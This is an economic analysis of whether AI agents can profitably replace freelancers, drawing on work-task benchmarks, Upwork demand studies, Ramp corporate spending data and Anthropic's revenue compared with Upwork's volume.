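Under the rule for trying an agent first, an attempt and its checking should cost no more than the chance of acceptance times the human price. For the July models, the limits are:

| Model | Chance of acceptance | Limit for a $600 project | Limit for a $200 project | Budget cap in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | $38 | $13 | $50 |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | $50 | $17 | $50 |
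| Fable 5 | 15.8% | $95 | $32 | $150 |

An agent that spent its whole budget on every project would therefore have saved the client nothing. With Fable 5, the client would have lost an average of $55 per attempt, even if checking the work were free. But the Center for AI Safety set the budget caps so that most projects would finish without reaching them, so the average attempt cost less than the cap, and possibly much less.

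Checking the agent's work could easily cost more than running the agent. In OpenAI's GDPval test, an expert's review cost about 24 percent as much as having the expert do the task. At that rate, checking a $600 project would cost $143, and trying Fable 5 on every project would lose money even if the model were free. But a client can probably judge an animation or a logo more quickly than a legal memo, so $143 may be too high for many of these projects.

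Fable 5.2's work has a 41.3 percent chance of being accepted, so an attempt at a $600 project is worth $248 on average. Subtracting $143 for checking leaves $105 to run the agent. The model costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. For $100, a client could have it read 7.5 million tokens and write a million, about the length of several long novels.

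The best model isn't always worth the extra money. Fable 5.2's chance of acceptance is 20 percentage points higher than Opus 5.5's, which justifies paying up to $120 more for an attempt at a $600 project, but only $40 more at a $200 project. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that for many tasks, Fable 5.2 isn't worth paying for at all.

These figures assume the client tries the agent on every project. A client who knows which projects suit agents does much better. Suppose 30 of Fable 5's 38 successes were among 60 projects that an experienced client could have picked out beforehand, such as audio editing and simple graphics. If every project costs $600 and every attempt costs the full $150, trying the agent on all 240 projects costs $36,000 and saves $22,800 in freelancers' fees, while trying it on just those 60 costs $9,000 and saves $18,000.

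### What "dollars earned" measures

Some benchmarks express results in money. OpenAI's SWE-Lancer (2025) gave models more than 1,400 software jobs from Upwork, priced at $1 million in total. The best model at the time correctly completed jobs priced at about $400,000 in total, though no client paid for the work.

The Remote Labor Index includes a similar measure, "dollars earned," which is the total that clients originally paid people for the projects an agent completes successfully. The maximum, $143,991, is the human wage bill for all the projects, though Mazeika and colleagues describe it as the "profit" from completing them.

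Suppose the 99 projects that Fable 5.2 completed cost clients $600 each. Its dollars earned would be $59,400, also the most a provider could charge for those projects. If competition pushed the price down to $60 per project, the provider would receive $5,940 and clients would save $53,460, before paying to have the work checked. An agent with the same benchmark result could therefore bring in very different revenues, depending on how many other companies sell equally good agents.

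Mazeika and colleagues also define *autoflation*, the percentage fall in the cost of completing all 240 projects if the client uses the cheapest successful method for each one. The client pays for an agent if an agent succeeded and for a person if none did. In symbols, autoflation is

1 − Σ min(cost of the human, cost of the cheapest successful agent) / Σ cost of the human

where both sums run over all the projects. An agent that fails counts as infinitely expensive, so the human's price applies. This is better than dollars earned because it subtracts the cost of running the agent on the projects it completes. But it ignores the cost of failed attempts, as if the client knew in advance which ones would succeed.

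That omission can reverse the result. Suppose Fable 5 is the only agent, each project costs $600 and each attempt costs $150. The client saves $450 on the 15.8 percent of projects that succeed, so autoflation is about 12 percent. But a client who tries the agent on every project pays $150 each time and avoids an average of $95 in freelancer fees, so the total cost rises by 9 percent, even before the cost of checking the work. Autoflation is the saving available to a client who knows in advance which projects the agent will complete successfully. Real clients will save less, though they should get closer to that figure with experience.

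### How other benchmarks compare

| | Remote Labor Index | GDPval | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Past freelance projects | Experts in 44 occupations | Bankers, consultants and corporate lawyers |
| Number of tasks | 240 | 1,320 | 480 |
| Average human time | 29 hours | 7 hours | 2 hours |
| Typical output | Designs, video, audio | Office documents | Short written answers |
| Who judges | People, against a professional's work | People, against an expert's work | An AI model, against a checklist |
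| Best score, February 2026 | 4% | 74% | 30% |
| Best later score | 41.3% | No comparable figure | 75.5% |

Mercor, which recruits experts to help train AI, runs the APEX-Agents benchmark. Claude Sonnet 5.5 has the top score, 75.5 percent, according to Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*. In June 2026, the top score was 49.6 percent, according to Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026). Mercor has since released a new version of the tasks, so some of the increase may not come from better models.

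The GDPval figure counts tasks on which experts preferred the model's work or called it a tie. More recent results often come from GDPval-AA, a version run by the company Artificial Analysis that compares models with each other instead of with people. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* reports a rating of 1,861 for that model. This rating shows which model is better, but not how often its work would satisfy a client, so it can't be used in the try-first rule.

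An agent's success rate on one kind of remote work is a poor guide to its success on another, even when both are done entirely on a computer. Opus 5.5 scores 73.5 percent on APEX-Agents but 21.3 percent on the Remote Labor Index. A likely reason is that most AI models handle text better than 3D models, video and sound. Project length is unlikely to explain the gap, since longer projects within the index weren't harder. The way the work is judged may also contribute, although Brand and Burnham think an AI judge is reasonable for APEX-Agents, whose checklists contain specific facts.

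The time a task takes a person is also a poor guide to how much the work is worth. Brand and Burnham point out that two hours of an experienced corporate lawyer's time can cost more than the average project in the Remote Labor Index. An agent that reliably saves a law firm those two hours could be worth more than one that replaces 29 hours of freelance animation.

Upwork's benchmark, UpBench, also uses past jobs from the company's platform, but experienced freelancers judge the work against a list of requirements and can give the agent feedback. Agents did considerably better with this feedback than without it. A buyer would have to count the expert's time as part of the agent's price, and paying $40 for an hour of feedback makes more sense if it rescues a $600 project than a $50 one.

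### Are the tasks too self-contained?

Brand and Burnham's main criticism of all three benchmarks is that the agent gets a single set of instructions, works alone and hands in one result. In an ordinary job, people ask what the boss meant, discover halfway through that the goal has changed, and keep track of company policies nobody mentioned. Brand and Burnham therefore expect high scores to coincide with professionals shifting towards delegating and checking work, rather than with whole jobs being replaced.

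The criticism applies less to freelance work because freelancers, like agents, usually know little about a client's business, so a written brief and a folder of files are fairly realistic. But the briefs in the Remote Labor Index came from professionals who had already completed the projects, and Mazeika and colleagues checked that nothing essential was missing. A real client may write two vague sentences and leave the freelancer to work out the rest. The benchmark omits the cost of writing a good brief, which is part of the delegation cost.

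In other ways, the test is harder on agents than a real job would be. A client who likes most of an animation can ask for a different ending, but the evaluators judge only the agent's final submission. The professional's version may already include changes the client requested. The agents also lacked some standard tools. In the earlier rounds, they worked on Linux, where Photoshop doesn't run, and had to use free alternatives.

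Tests with more context suggest that context does make work harder. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes tasks from companies' private software, where an agent has to follow each company's own rules for things like billing and tax. The best agent, Fable 5.1, solved 38.8 percent. Specific Labs ran the same ten tasks repeatedly, so a different ten could easily give a very different score.

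In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work and that none met the standard it sets for employees. One research organization's work isn't representative of remote work. By contrast, Fable 5.2 can replace the freelancer on about two-fifths of the projects in the index, so freelance prices already limit what someone could charge for that work. This doesn't mean that the model can replace two-fifths of remote employees, or that their salaries are a good measure of its value.

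### Sites where agents sell work

Benchmarks can be used to estimate how often agents succeed, but not what buyers would pay for their work. Marketplaces for agents could provide evidence of that. Amazon Web Services and Salesforce both opened one in 2025, but these mostly sell access to software, so customers still have to provide the jobs and check the results. A site that sold agents' finished work, as Fiverr does for freelancers, would have prices that are easier to compare with a freelancer's.

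The terms of sale would matter as much as the price. Suppose an agent costs its provider $50 per attempt and clients accept 41.3 percent of its work. A provider that charges for every attempt breaks even at $50. One that charges only for accepted work must charge about $121, because that fee also has to cover the rejected attempts. At these prices, clients pay the same average amount per accepted project either way.

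Outsiders could therefore learn from a competitive price for accepted work what each success costs, including the failed attempts. Benchmarks leave this out. If the price on such a site settled near $121 for projects that used to cost $600, clients would save up to $479 on each success, minus what they spent checking all the attempts.

Early prices could still be misleading. A provider may sell below cost to attract customers, or list only the jobs that its agent does best. Clients may also buy a cheap first job out of curiosity, so repeat purchases would be better evidence that the work was worth the money.

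Sales volume would be at least as useful as the price. It could provide the figure still needed to calculate the upper bound on buyers' gain, if the marketplace separated jobs that clients would otherwise have given to freelancers from jobs they would never have posted.

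## Freelance demand and prices since ChatGPT

No site that sells agents' finished work has published its sales, so the best evidence of how clients respond to AI is how their hiring of people has changed. Freelance platforms should show the response early because, as Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* explains, freelance contracts adjust much faster than employment does. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, clients have posted fewer of the jobs that language models do well. On Upwork, the effect was larger in the year to March 2026 than before.

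### How the studies isolate the effect of AI

Most of the studies use difference-in-differences, comparing the change in demand for work highly exposed to AI with the change for less exposed work. Work is highly exposed if a language model could do or speed up much of it.

Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2024), in *Who Is AI Replacing?*, applied the method to 1.2 million fixed-price job posts on a large platform between July 2021 and July 2023. They compared writing, software and engineering with work they considered manual: data entry, audio and video. After ChatGPT's release, average weekly posts fell by about 39 percent for writing and about 12 percent for manual work. Writing posts were then at 61 percent of their earlier level and manual posts at 88 percent, so writing fell by about 30 percent relative to manual work.

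This comparison removes the effect of anything that affects all work equally, such as a general slump after the pandemic boom in online work, but not the effect of a slump that hits software companies harder than people who need videos edited. Demirci and colleagues therefore left out blockchain and cryptocurrency jobs, because that industry was in its own downturn.

The result also depends on the comparison group. Posts for data entry fell by about 21 percent, much more than posts for audio or video. The study's averages give quite different answers if only some of the manual work serves as the comparison:

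| Kind of work | Fall in posts | Relative to all three manual kinds | Relative to data entry only | Relative to audio and video only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 39% | 30% | 22% | 34% |
| Software, apps and websites | 30% | 21% | 11% | 25% |
| Engineering | 21% | 10% | 0% | 16% |

Data entry is a questionable example of work that AI doesn't affect. A language model could halve the time for 21 percent of data-entry tasks but only 5 percent of software developers' tasks, according to the exposure scores that Siddiq and Zhang use. If ChatGPT did reduce demand for data entry, the estimates in the last column are better. But if data entry fell only because of the general slump, the slump may also explain some of the apparent effect on software.

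Google searches provide some separate evidence that ChatGPT was responsible. Demirci and colleagues measured how often people searched for "ChatGPT" together with each kind of work, such as "ChatGPT writing". Job posts fell about 8 percent more for each standard deviation increase in these searches. A general slump wouldn't obviously produce this pattern.

Freelancers can also move between categories. *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) followed 132,260 freelancers who bid for jobs before and after ChatGPT's release. Many, especially the most skilled, shifted towards programming, which ChatGPT had made easier to enter. When displaced writers move into less exposed work, they take jobs from the people already there. This lowers earnings in the comparison group too, so a study of earnings understates the effect on writers. Counting job posts largely avoids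 this problem, because clients write the posts.

Freelancers' own use of AI makes earnings harder to interpret. Suppose a copywriter uses ChatGPT to write a brochure in two hours instead of five. If she bills by the hour, she earns 60 percent less for the same brochure. Under a fixed-price contract, her recorded earnings on the platform stay the same, even though she has saved three hours.

### The first year

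| Study | Data | Work counted as exposed | Change relative to other work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hui and colleagues | 79,322 Upwork freelancers, to April 2023 | Writing and editing | Jobs down 2%, earnings down 5.2% |
| Demirci and colleagues | 1.2 million posts, to July 2023 | Writing, software, engineering | Posts down 21% |
| Liu and colleagues | 1.6 million jobs, to August 2023 | Most work without images | Posts down 20%, bids per job up 15% |
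| Teutloff and colleagues | Over 3 million posts, to September 2023 | Work a non-expert could do with ChatGPT | Posts down 25% |

*The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2024) reports the smallest estimates. Its estimate of a 2 percent fall in the number of jobs is misleading, because most freelancers start no job in a typical month and the formula used to handle those zeros shrinks the result. The study also reports that a writer's chance of getting any new job in a month fell by 1.2 percentage points, or about a tenth, and that writers who did get work got 4.7 percent fewer jobs. Together, these figures imply that the number of jobs fell by about 14 percent, which is much closer to the other studies' estimates.

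Monthly earnings among writers with work fell by 5.1 percent, about as much as the number of jobs did. This estimate is imprecise, but it suggests that clients first responded by hiring less often and that pay per job had hardly changed by April 2023.

*Winners and losers of generative AI* (Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues, 2025) divided posts into 116 groups by the skills they required. The researchers used GPT-4o to label each group and checked the labels by hand. They called work "substitutable" if a non-expert could use a language model to do it about as well as an expert. Posts for this work fell by 7 percent after ChatGPT's release, while posts for unaffected work rose. The 25 percent in the table is the gap that opened between the two, not the share of jobs that disappeared.

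The decline was concentrated in jobs of up to three weeks. Posts for writing "About Us" pages fell by 59 percent relative to unaffected work, and posts for translation between western European languages fell by 23 percent. Meanwhile, posts for machine learning rose by 24 percent, and demand for people to build AI chatbots nearly tripled.

The studies disagree about programming. Demirci and colleagues found a large fall in software posts, but Teutloff and colleagues found no significant change in the broad group of work, including most programming, where ChatGPT helps experts without replacing them. The comparison groups may explain part of this difference. Teutloff and colleagues counted graphic design as unaffected because ChatGPT couldn't produce images in 2022. But other AI systems could, and Demirci and colleagues estimate that these image generators reduced graphic design posts by 18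 percent. Comparing programming with work that is also losing demand to AI makes any fall in programming look smaller than it is.

Fewer jobs meant more competition for each one, as the 2025 version of *Who Is AI Replacing?* also found. In the more exposed parts of the market, Liu and colleagues found that job posts fell by 20 percent and bids by only 15 percent (reported as 22 and 17 percent, which are changes in logarithms). The total value of completed contracts fell by 27 or 29 percent, depending on which of the paper's two figures is correct. Because contract value fell more than job posts did, clients were probably paying less per job, filling fewer of their posts or posting smaller jobs. The comparison group is small because the study counts 917 of its 1,083 submarkets as exposed.

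Hui and colleagues found that after ChatGPT appeared, freelance writers with higher past earnings and better ratings lost at least as much work as others, and possibly more. These writers charged more than others and didn't cut their prices much. One explanation is that AI helped weaker writers produce better work, so clients had less reason to pay for the best. Another is that top freelancers did more of the jobs that AI is good at.

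### Three more years on Upwork

Siddiq and Zhang extend the record to March 2026. Their study covers 49,610 Upwork freelancers and 2.26 million contracts, starting in January 2021. They compare the most exposed category, translation, with categories with no measured exposure, such as audio production. After ChatGPT's release, contracts per worker fell by about 7 percent more in translation than in the unexposed categories. In the last year of data, the relative fall was 9.6 percent.

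The true fall in contracts is probably larger than 7 percent. Siddiq and Zhang added one to each worker's number of contracts so that they could take logarithms when the number was zero, and the 7 percent is the fall in that sum. Workers had no contracts in 52 percent of quarters. If that share also holds for the most exposed category, and everyone in it lost the same proportion of contracts, the 7 percent figure implies a loss of between about 14 and 28 percent.

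Siddiq and Zhang mainly wanted to find out whether clients now care less about skill and more about price. For each quarter, they built a model that predicts a worker's contracts from the worker's self-description, credentials, Upwork reputation and hourly rate. They ran the model with every combination of these four inputs and averaged how much each one changed the prediction. They then compared how these averages changed over time in more and less exposed categories.

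In the most exposed category, the combined contribution of the three kinds of skill information fell by 7.8 percent, and the contribution of price rose by 1.1 percent. Siddiq and Zhang conclude that AI is making labour more like a commodity, which buyers choose mainly by price.

The 7.8 percent is weaker evidence for this than it appears. The four contributions have to add up to predicted demand, so when demand falls by 7 percent, at least one of them must fall. Profiles also show what kind of work someone does. If clients hire fewer translators, the word "translation" predicts fewer contracts, and the measured contribution of translators' skills falls, even if clients still strongly prefer good translators to bad ones. The rise in price's contribution is more informative because it goes against the general decline.

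A more direct test is whether cheaper freelancers gained work at the expense of expensive ones. Over the whole period after ChatGPT's release, the gap in demand between higher-priced and lower-priced freelancers narrowed by 3.2 percent more in the most exposed category than in unexposed ones, a difference that could be due to chance. In the last year of that period, it narrowed by 7.9 percent more. The gap between freelancers with strong and weak skill signals narrowed by 10.3 percent more.

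Even these results are less certain than you would expect from a sample of almost 50,000 people, because everyone in a job category has the same exposure score and there are only 102 categories. Siddiq and Zhang shuffled the scores among the categories 2,000 times to see how often chance alone would produce changes as large as the real ones. For the last year, about 12 percent of the shuffles produced a change at least that large in the price gap, and about 17 percent did in the skill gap. Only 0.5 percent produced both, so the two results together are more convincing than either alone.

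All the profiles come from a single snapshot in March 2026, and the study includes only people who had at least one contract in 2022. Freelancers who closed their accounts are missing, so the study probably understates the losses if those people left because they had no work. It also leaves out newcomers, so if clients replaced established translators with people who joined in 2024, it would show a fall in demand even though clients were hiring as much as before. The hourly rates are also from 2026, so they don't show how much freelancers had already cut their rates.

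The exposure scores are also out of date. They measure what a language model could do without other tools, and put graphic design at zero and most software development at about 5 percent. AI has since become good at both, so the less exposed group now includes a lot of work that agents can do, which would make the measured effect too small.

### Jobs that ask for AI

*The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026) compares what people use ChatGPT for with what clients hire freelancers to do on Upwork. Three of the six researchers work at OpenAI, which sells ChatGPT, and three work at Upwork, which earns money when clients hire freelancers. Both companies have an interest in showing that AI and freelancers can thrive together. The study describes patterns and doesn't claim to identify their causes.

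For each of 63 categories of work, the researchers divided its share of ChatGPT conversations in late 2025 by its share of Upwork posts in early 2023. If people use ChatGPT in place of freelancers, categories with a high ratio should have lost share on Upwork and those with a low ratio should have gained it. This was true of 43 of the 63. Content writing, for example, made up 14.5 percent of a sample of ChatGPT conversations but 1.3 percent of Upwork posts in the first half of 2026. Between early 2023 and early 2025, content writing posts fell more than twice as fast as Upwork posts overall.

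The other 20 categories don't fit. Six gained share on Upwork although people used ChatGPT for them a lot, and 14 lost share although people used it little. Some of the 43 that fit must do so by coincidence, since perhaps half the categories would fit even if ChatGPT had no effect. And because the shares add up to 100 percent, a category can gain share while its number of posts falls.

The sample covers consumer ChatGPT accounts, so it misses work that companies give to specialized coding agents. This omission might help explain why web development lost more share than any other category in the year to early 2026, despite making up less than half a percent of ChatGPT conversations. But mobile app development gained the most share over the same year, and coding agents can presumably build apps too.

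Chin and colleagues also looked at posts that ask for AI skills, require AI tools or involve improving something AI has made. Fixed-price budgets for these posts were about 52 percent higher than for other posts in the same category and month. Hourly contracts suggest that clients with AI-related projects were mainly buying more work rather than paying a premium for AI expertise. The hourly rates offered were only 1.5 percent higher, while freelancers worked 41 percent more hours in the first 90 days.

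One possible reason is that AI makes each part of a project cheaper, so clients attempt bigger projects. A company that once wanted a short product video might now order a whole series. That would suggest that demand is elastic. But companies that want AI may have larger projects to begin with, and comparing their budgets with other clients' can't rule this out. Many of these posts are also for building AI systems. Chatbots and machine-learning models were the largest group of tasks, at 17.8 percent in 2025, and demand for people to build AI is weak evidence of demand for work that AI has made cheaper.

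### When a client says AI could do it

Platform records rarely show how a client and a freelancer agree on a price. For *Using the Tool That Replaces You*, Hasan (2026) interviewed 30 freelancers in Bangladesh between May and August 2025. Twenty-one used generative AI in their work, 16 said it was replacing freelance work, and 13 reported both.

One search-engine and social-media marketer said some clients offer less than she asks for a design or project. When she asks why, they tell her, "I can do this with AI, too." These clients still hire a person, but the claim lowers their offer even though nobody checks whether AI could do the job.

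Suppose a freelancer asks $100 for a design, and the client believes she could make an equally good one with AI in $60 worth of her own time. She won't pay more than $60. If the freelancer would rather do the job for $60 than lose it, the $40 reduction is a transfer from the freelancer to the client. No job disappears, and no AI company earns anything. If the client is wrong about what AI can do, the freelancer could refuse and wait for her to find out, but that is risky when many others are bidding.

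Another participant said that freelancers he knew used to have an unwritten rule against designing a logo for less than $5, but that people now charge $1 to $3. He blamed inexperienced freelancers for undercutting the rest, then design templates and AI. Since AI was only one of the causes he named, the price of a simple logo may have fallen even without it.

Clients had also changed what they wanted. A web developer told Hasan that clients often build 60 to 70 percent of a software project with AI, then get stuck and need a fairly senior developer to finish it. These clients buy fewer hours of work, but the work is harder.

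Only three of the 30 interviewees described pressure on prices, and Hasan didn't interview any clients. The interviews show how AI can lower a price without doing any of the work, but not how often this happens.

### What a shrinking market says about agents' value

A fall in client spending on freelancers can be a sign that buyers are gaining a lot. By itself, it doesn't show that the work was never worth much, or that agents who do it can't be worth much.

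Suppose clients buy 1,000 blog posts a month from freelancers at $50 each. Then AI becomes able to write equally good ones for $5 each, including the cost of the client's time. Clients move 700 of the posts to AI, and freelancers cut their price to $40 to keep the other 300. Freelancers' income falls from $50,000 to $12,000, a drop of 76 percent. Clients save $45 on each of the 700 posts and $10 on each of the 300, so they gain $34,500 a month, not counting the benefit of any extra posts that are worth buying at $5 but weren't at $50. Only $3,500 of the $50,000 they used to pay freelancers now goes on AI.

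A 76 percent fall in freelancers' income could also result from clients losing interest in blogs, in which case AI would have brought clients nothing. Comparing exposed with less exposed work provides evidence that AI caused some of the decline. Clients who switched by choice must have expected AI to be the better deal, but job posts don't show how much better because they don't include what clients spend on AI instead. Measuring that requires payment records, such as the data from the corporate-card company Ramp in *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026).

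Falling freelance rates can lead researchers to underestimate the gain from AI, as in the bookkeeping example, and falling volumes make the underestimate worse. A researcher who arrived after the change would see 300 posts a month selling at $40. With AI at $5, the lower bound on buyers' gain would be $35 times 300, or $10,500, but this counts only the further gain from moving the last 300 posts to AI. Compared with a world without AI, where 1,000 posts sold at $50, the lower bound is $45 times 1,000, or $45,000, of which clients already receive $34,500. As AI takes over more of the work, a lower bound based on current freelance sales shrinks towards zero.

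The $3.9 billion a year that a free AI agent would save Upwork's clients does not include whatever they have already gained from AI since 2022. A better estimate of the total would start from prices and volumes before ChatGPT and adjust them for inflation and for the change in work less exposed to AI.

Average prices can mislead because AI changes which jobs are left. Suppose a platform has six simple jobs at $20 and four difficult ones at $100, for an average of $52. If AI replaces freelancers on all the simple jobs and the price of the difficult ones falls to $80, the average rises to $80, although no job pays more than before. The average can also fall without anyone cutting their rates if clients switch to cheaper freelancers, as they seem to have done in Upwork categories exposed to AI. Tracking the price of one clearly defined job, such as translating 1,000 words of a contract, would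 avoid both problems.

Most of this evidence is about chatbots that help people with their work rather than agents that complete whole projects. Siddiq and Zhang's data end in March 2026, before most of the rise in agents' scores on the Remote Labor Index. Upwork's quarterly volume fell about 10 percent between the end of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, which may be an early effect of better agents. But that figure covers all kinds of work, so it can't separate the effect of agents from a general fall in demand.

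## What firms spend on AI and on freelancers

Ramp issues corporate cards and pays bills for American businesses, so its records show what the same firm pays to Upwork and to OpenAI. *Payrolls to Prompts*, by Ryan Stevens, Ramp's director of applied science, uses these records to follow firms that paid a freelance platform in each of the first two quarters of 2022. It covers their spending from the third quarter of 2021 to the third quarter of 2025. At the end of 2021, 0.66 percent of their spending went to seven platforms, including Upwork and Fiverr, and none went to OpenAI or Anthropic. By late 2025, the platforms' share was 0.14 percent and the two AI companies' share was 2.85 percent. More than half of the firms that paid platforms in the second quarter of 2022 paid them nothing in the same quarter of 2025.

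The AI companies' share is now more than four times what the platforms' share was in 2021. Unless AI costs far more than freelancers did, these firms must be spending most of this money on something other than the work they used to buy on platforms.

### How the study reaches three cents

To estimate how much AI spending replaces a dollar of freelance spending, Stevens sorted the firms into four groups by the platforms' share of their spending in the second quarter of 2022. He expected the heaviest users of freelancers to gain most from learning to use AI. Using difference-in-differences, he compared each group's changes with those of the lightest users, then divided one result by the other:

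AI spending per freelance dollar removed = extra rise in AI's share / extra fall in platforms' share

AI's share rose by 0.8 percentage points more among the heaviest users than among the lightest, and the platforms' share fell by 15 points more. Stevens puts the ratio at $0.03 of AI spending for each dollar of freelance spending removed. For the next-heaviest users, whose platform share fell by 2 points, he puts it at $0.30. He thinks the true ratio is most likely between the two. Ramp's *AI's first substitution*, a summary for general readers, describes the saving as roughly 25-fold.

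These numbers aren't quite consistent. Dividing 0.8 by 15 gives about five cents, and rounding can't explain the difference from three. A ratio of three cents would also mean a 33-fold saving, while the paper reports 20- to 25-fold, so four or five cents looks more likely. What the ratio leaves out is a bigger problem than the arithmetic.

### What else could produce such a ratio

The calculation uses shares of spending, and a share can fall because a firm's total spending grows. Suppose a start-up spends $10,000 a month, including $2,000 on a freelance designer. Three years later it spends $100,000 a month, still pays the designer $2,000, and pays $1,000 for AI. The designer's share has fallen from 20 to 2 percent, and AI's share has risen from zero to 1 percent. The formula gives about six cents of AI spending per freelance dollar removed, although the firm hasn't removed any. The firms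 in the study also cut their total platform spending in dollars, but only from around the third quarter of 2024, almost two years after ChatGPT appeared.

Choosing firms because they used freelancers in early 2022 can also make hiring appear to fall when it hasn't. Suppose 1,000 firms each need freelancers in one year out of five, at random. About 200 would be hiring in 2022, and only about 40 of those would be hiring in 2025. A study of the 200 would find that four-fifths had stopped, even though total hiring by the 1,000 firms hadn't changed. Comparing heavy users with light users doesn't solve this, because heavy users' spending can fall further. If half of the 15-point fall would have happened anyway, the ratio doubles, from about five cents to about eleven.

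Stevens also acknowledges that the heaviest users' platform share may already have been falling before ChatGPT, since it was significantly higher in the last quarter of 2021 than in the first half of 2022. He points out that the later fall was much larger and more lasting. This somewhat eases the concern, but a fall caused by firms outgrowing their freelancers would also last.

The ratio omits some of the cost of AI, which makes AI look cheaper than it is. Stevens left out Google, Microsoft and Meta because he couldn't reliably separate their AI products from their other products. He also couldn't observe what firms spent on servers or on engineers to maintain AI systems. The ratio leaves out employees' time too, which may matter more. If a firm replaces a freelancer who charged $1,000 a month for newsletters with $30 worth of AI and five hours of an employee's time at $40 an hour, the replacement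 costs $230 a month. The payment records would include only the $30, so the replacement would appear to cost three cents for each dollar previously paid to the freelancer, instead of 23 cents.

The method also ignores any rise in AI spending common to heavy and light users of freelancers. Across all the firms, AI's share rose by 2.85 points while the platforms' share fell by 0.52, or about $5.50 of added AI spending for each dollar cut from freelance spending. That ratio is not a credible estimate of what it costs to replace a freelancer. Both estimates come from the same payments, but the result depends heavily on how much of a firm's AI spending is assigned to work that freelancers used to do.

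Even a perfectly measured spending ratio would not give the relative price of AI and freelancers, because firms may not be buying the same amount of work. Thirty cents on the dollar could mean that AI costs a third as much and firms buy slightly less, or that it costs a tenth as much and firms buy three times as much, as in the bookkeeping example with an elasticity of 0.5. Buyers gain more in the second case, but both cases look the same in payment records.

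The study therefore supports the evidence from job posts that some firms are replacing freelancers with AI. It also adds evidence that replacing them is cheap, but it doesn't establish that AI does a dollar's worth of freelance work for three cents.

### Heavy AI spenders hire more staff

Ramp's other study appears to point the opposite way. Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026), in *A New Look at AI’s Impact on Jobs*, linked Ramp's payment data for 21,559 American firms to employment records that Revelio Labs compiles from online professional profiles. A firm counted as an adopter once it had spent at least $100 a month on AI for three months in a row. The researchers compared adopters with firms that had not yet adopted AI but later did.

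The third of adopters that spent the most on AI per employee in those three months, 1,664 firms, spent an average of about $34 per employee a month. After adoption, their headcount was 10.2 percent higher than the comparison implied it would otherwise have been, and their entry-level headcount was 12 percent higher. The other adopters spent about $3 per employee, and their headcount barely changed.

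The 10.2 percent is an average over the first 24 months, although both the paper and Ramp's *Companies hire more after AI adoption* also describe it as growth over two years. The estimated effect was close to zero at first, then reached about 7 percent after six months, 21 percent after a year and 32 percent after 18 months. Kharazian and colleagues suggest that firms need time to learn how to use AI.

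AI probably didn't cause all of this. The heavy spenders had an average of 27 employees, so they were spending about $10,800 a year on AI at first. A 10 percent higher headcount is nearly three more people, who would cost about $340,000 a year at these firms' average salary. AI spending rose later, but a more natural explanation is that some start-ups raised money and spent it on both AI and hiring. Adopters were much more likely than other firms to have venture capital. Comparing them with later adopters helps address this only if the later adopters weren't still waiting to raise money.

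Heavy spenders' headcount also differed significantly from the comparison firms' in three of the 11 earlier months that Kharazian and colleagues checked. When they divided firms by sector, the effect was statistically significant only in the information sector, which includes software, internet and media companies.

Still, the two Ramp studies can both be right. Freelancers on Upwork aren't on the client's staff, so a firm can stop hiring them while its headcount grows. AI may even encourage this, because an employee who can make a decent brochure with AI no longer needs to find and brief a freelancer.

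Cheaper work can also lead a firm to expand, as savings from offshoring can. Ramp suggests that a small firm without an engineering or finance team can use AI to do work it once had to hire people for, and then grow. A growing software firm could need more salespeople and customer-service staff, and headcount in both roles rose among the heavy spenders. But if these firms took customers from rivals, total employment might not have risen.

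The headcount study also gives a reason to doubt the three-cent ratio. If firms that buy a lot of AI grow faster, the freelance platforms' share of their spending will shrink faster even if the firms keep every freelancer.

### Anthropic's revenue and Upwork's volume

Outside Ramp's sample, AI companies' sales have also overtaken freelance volume. Anthropic's revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.38 billion a year earlier, according to Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). Clients paid $914 million through Upwork in the same quarter, so Anthropic's revenue was nearly 19 times Upwork's volume, compared with less than 1.5 times a year earlier. Using Upwork's revenue of $186 million instead would make the ratio about five times as large, because that figure leaves out most of what clients pay.

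AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) puts Anthropic's revenue for the year so far at $33.2 billion, more than eight times the amount Upwork handled in the 12 months to September.

Much of Anthropic's revenue doesn't come from agents. Some customers pay to chat with Claude, and others build Anthropic's models into their own products. But if even 5.4 percent of the third-quarter revenue came from agents, customers spent more on Anthropic's agents than on Upwork's freelancers.

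The true share is probably higher. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was bringing in more than $2.5 billion a year in February, according to Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*. That was about 13 percent of Anthropic's revenue at the time. If Claude Code's share stayed the same, it brought in about $2.2 billion in the third quarter, more than twice Upwork's volume. That estimate leaves out Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, and agents that other companies run on Anthropic's models. But programmers often direct Claude Code closely, so some of its use is more like an assistant's than an agent's.

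Anthropic's existing customers were paying about nine times as much in September as they had earlier, a net revenue retention of about 900 percent. Curiosity is unlikely to explain spending on this scale. Anthropic's operating expenses were $17.5 billion in the third quarter, Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, and its customers together paid nearly enough to cover them, so deep subsidies don't explain the spending either.

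The effort of delegating work probably holds down demand for freelancers. Coding agents avoid much of that effort, because programmers already have the files open and know what they want. Buyers could therefore spend more on agents than they spend on freelance platforms.

Agents that only replaced existing Upwork freelancers could save clients at most the $3.9 billion a year they now pay. Most of Anthropic's revenue probably comes from other work, especially programming inside firms. Business users who don't write code spend less than $75 a month on average, according to Rijo's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (2026). Anthropic's revenue is therefore weak evidence of how much firms would pay for agents that do bookkeeping or design.

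Anthropic's revenue is also below an upper limit based on all offshore work. At its third-quarter rate, it would total about $68 billion a year, a little over a quarter of India's exports of IT and business services.

### Falling prices make spending misleading

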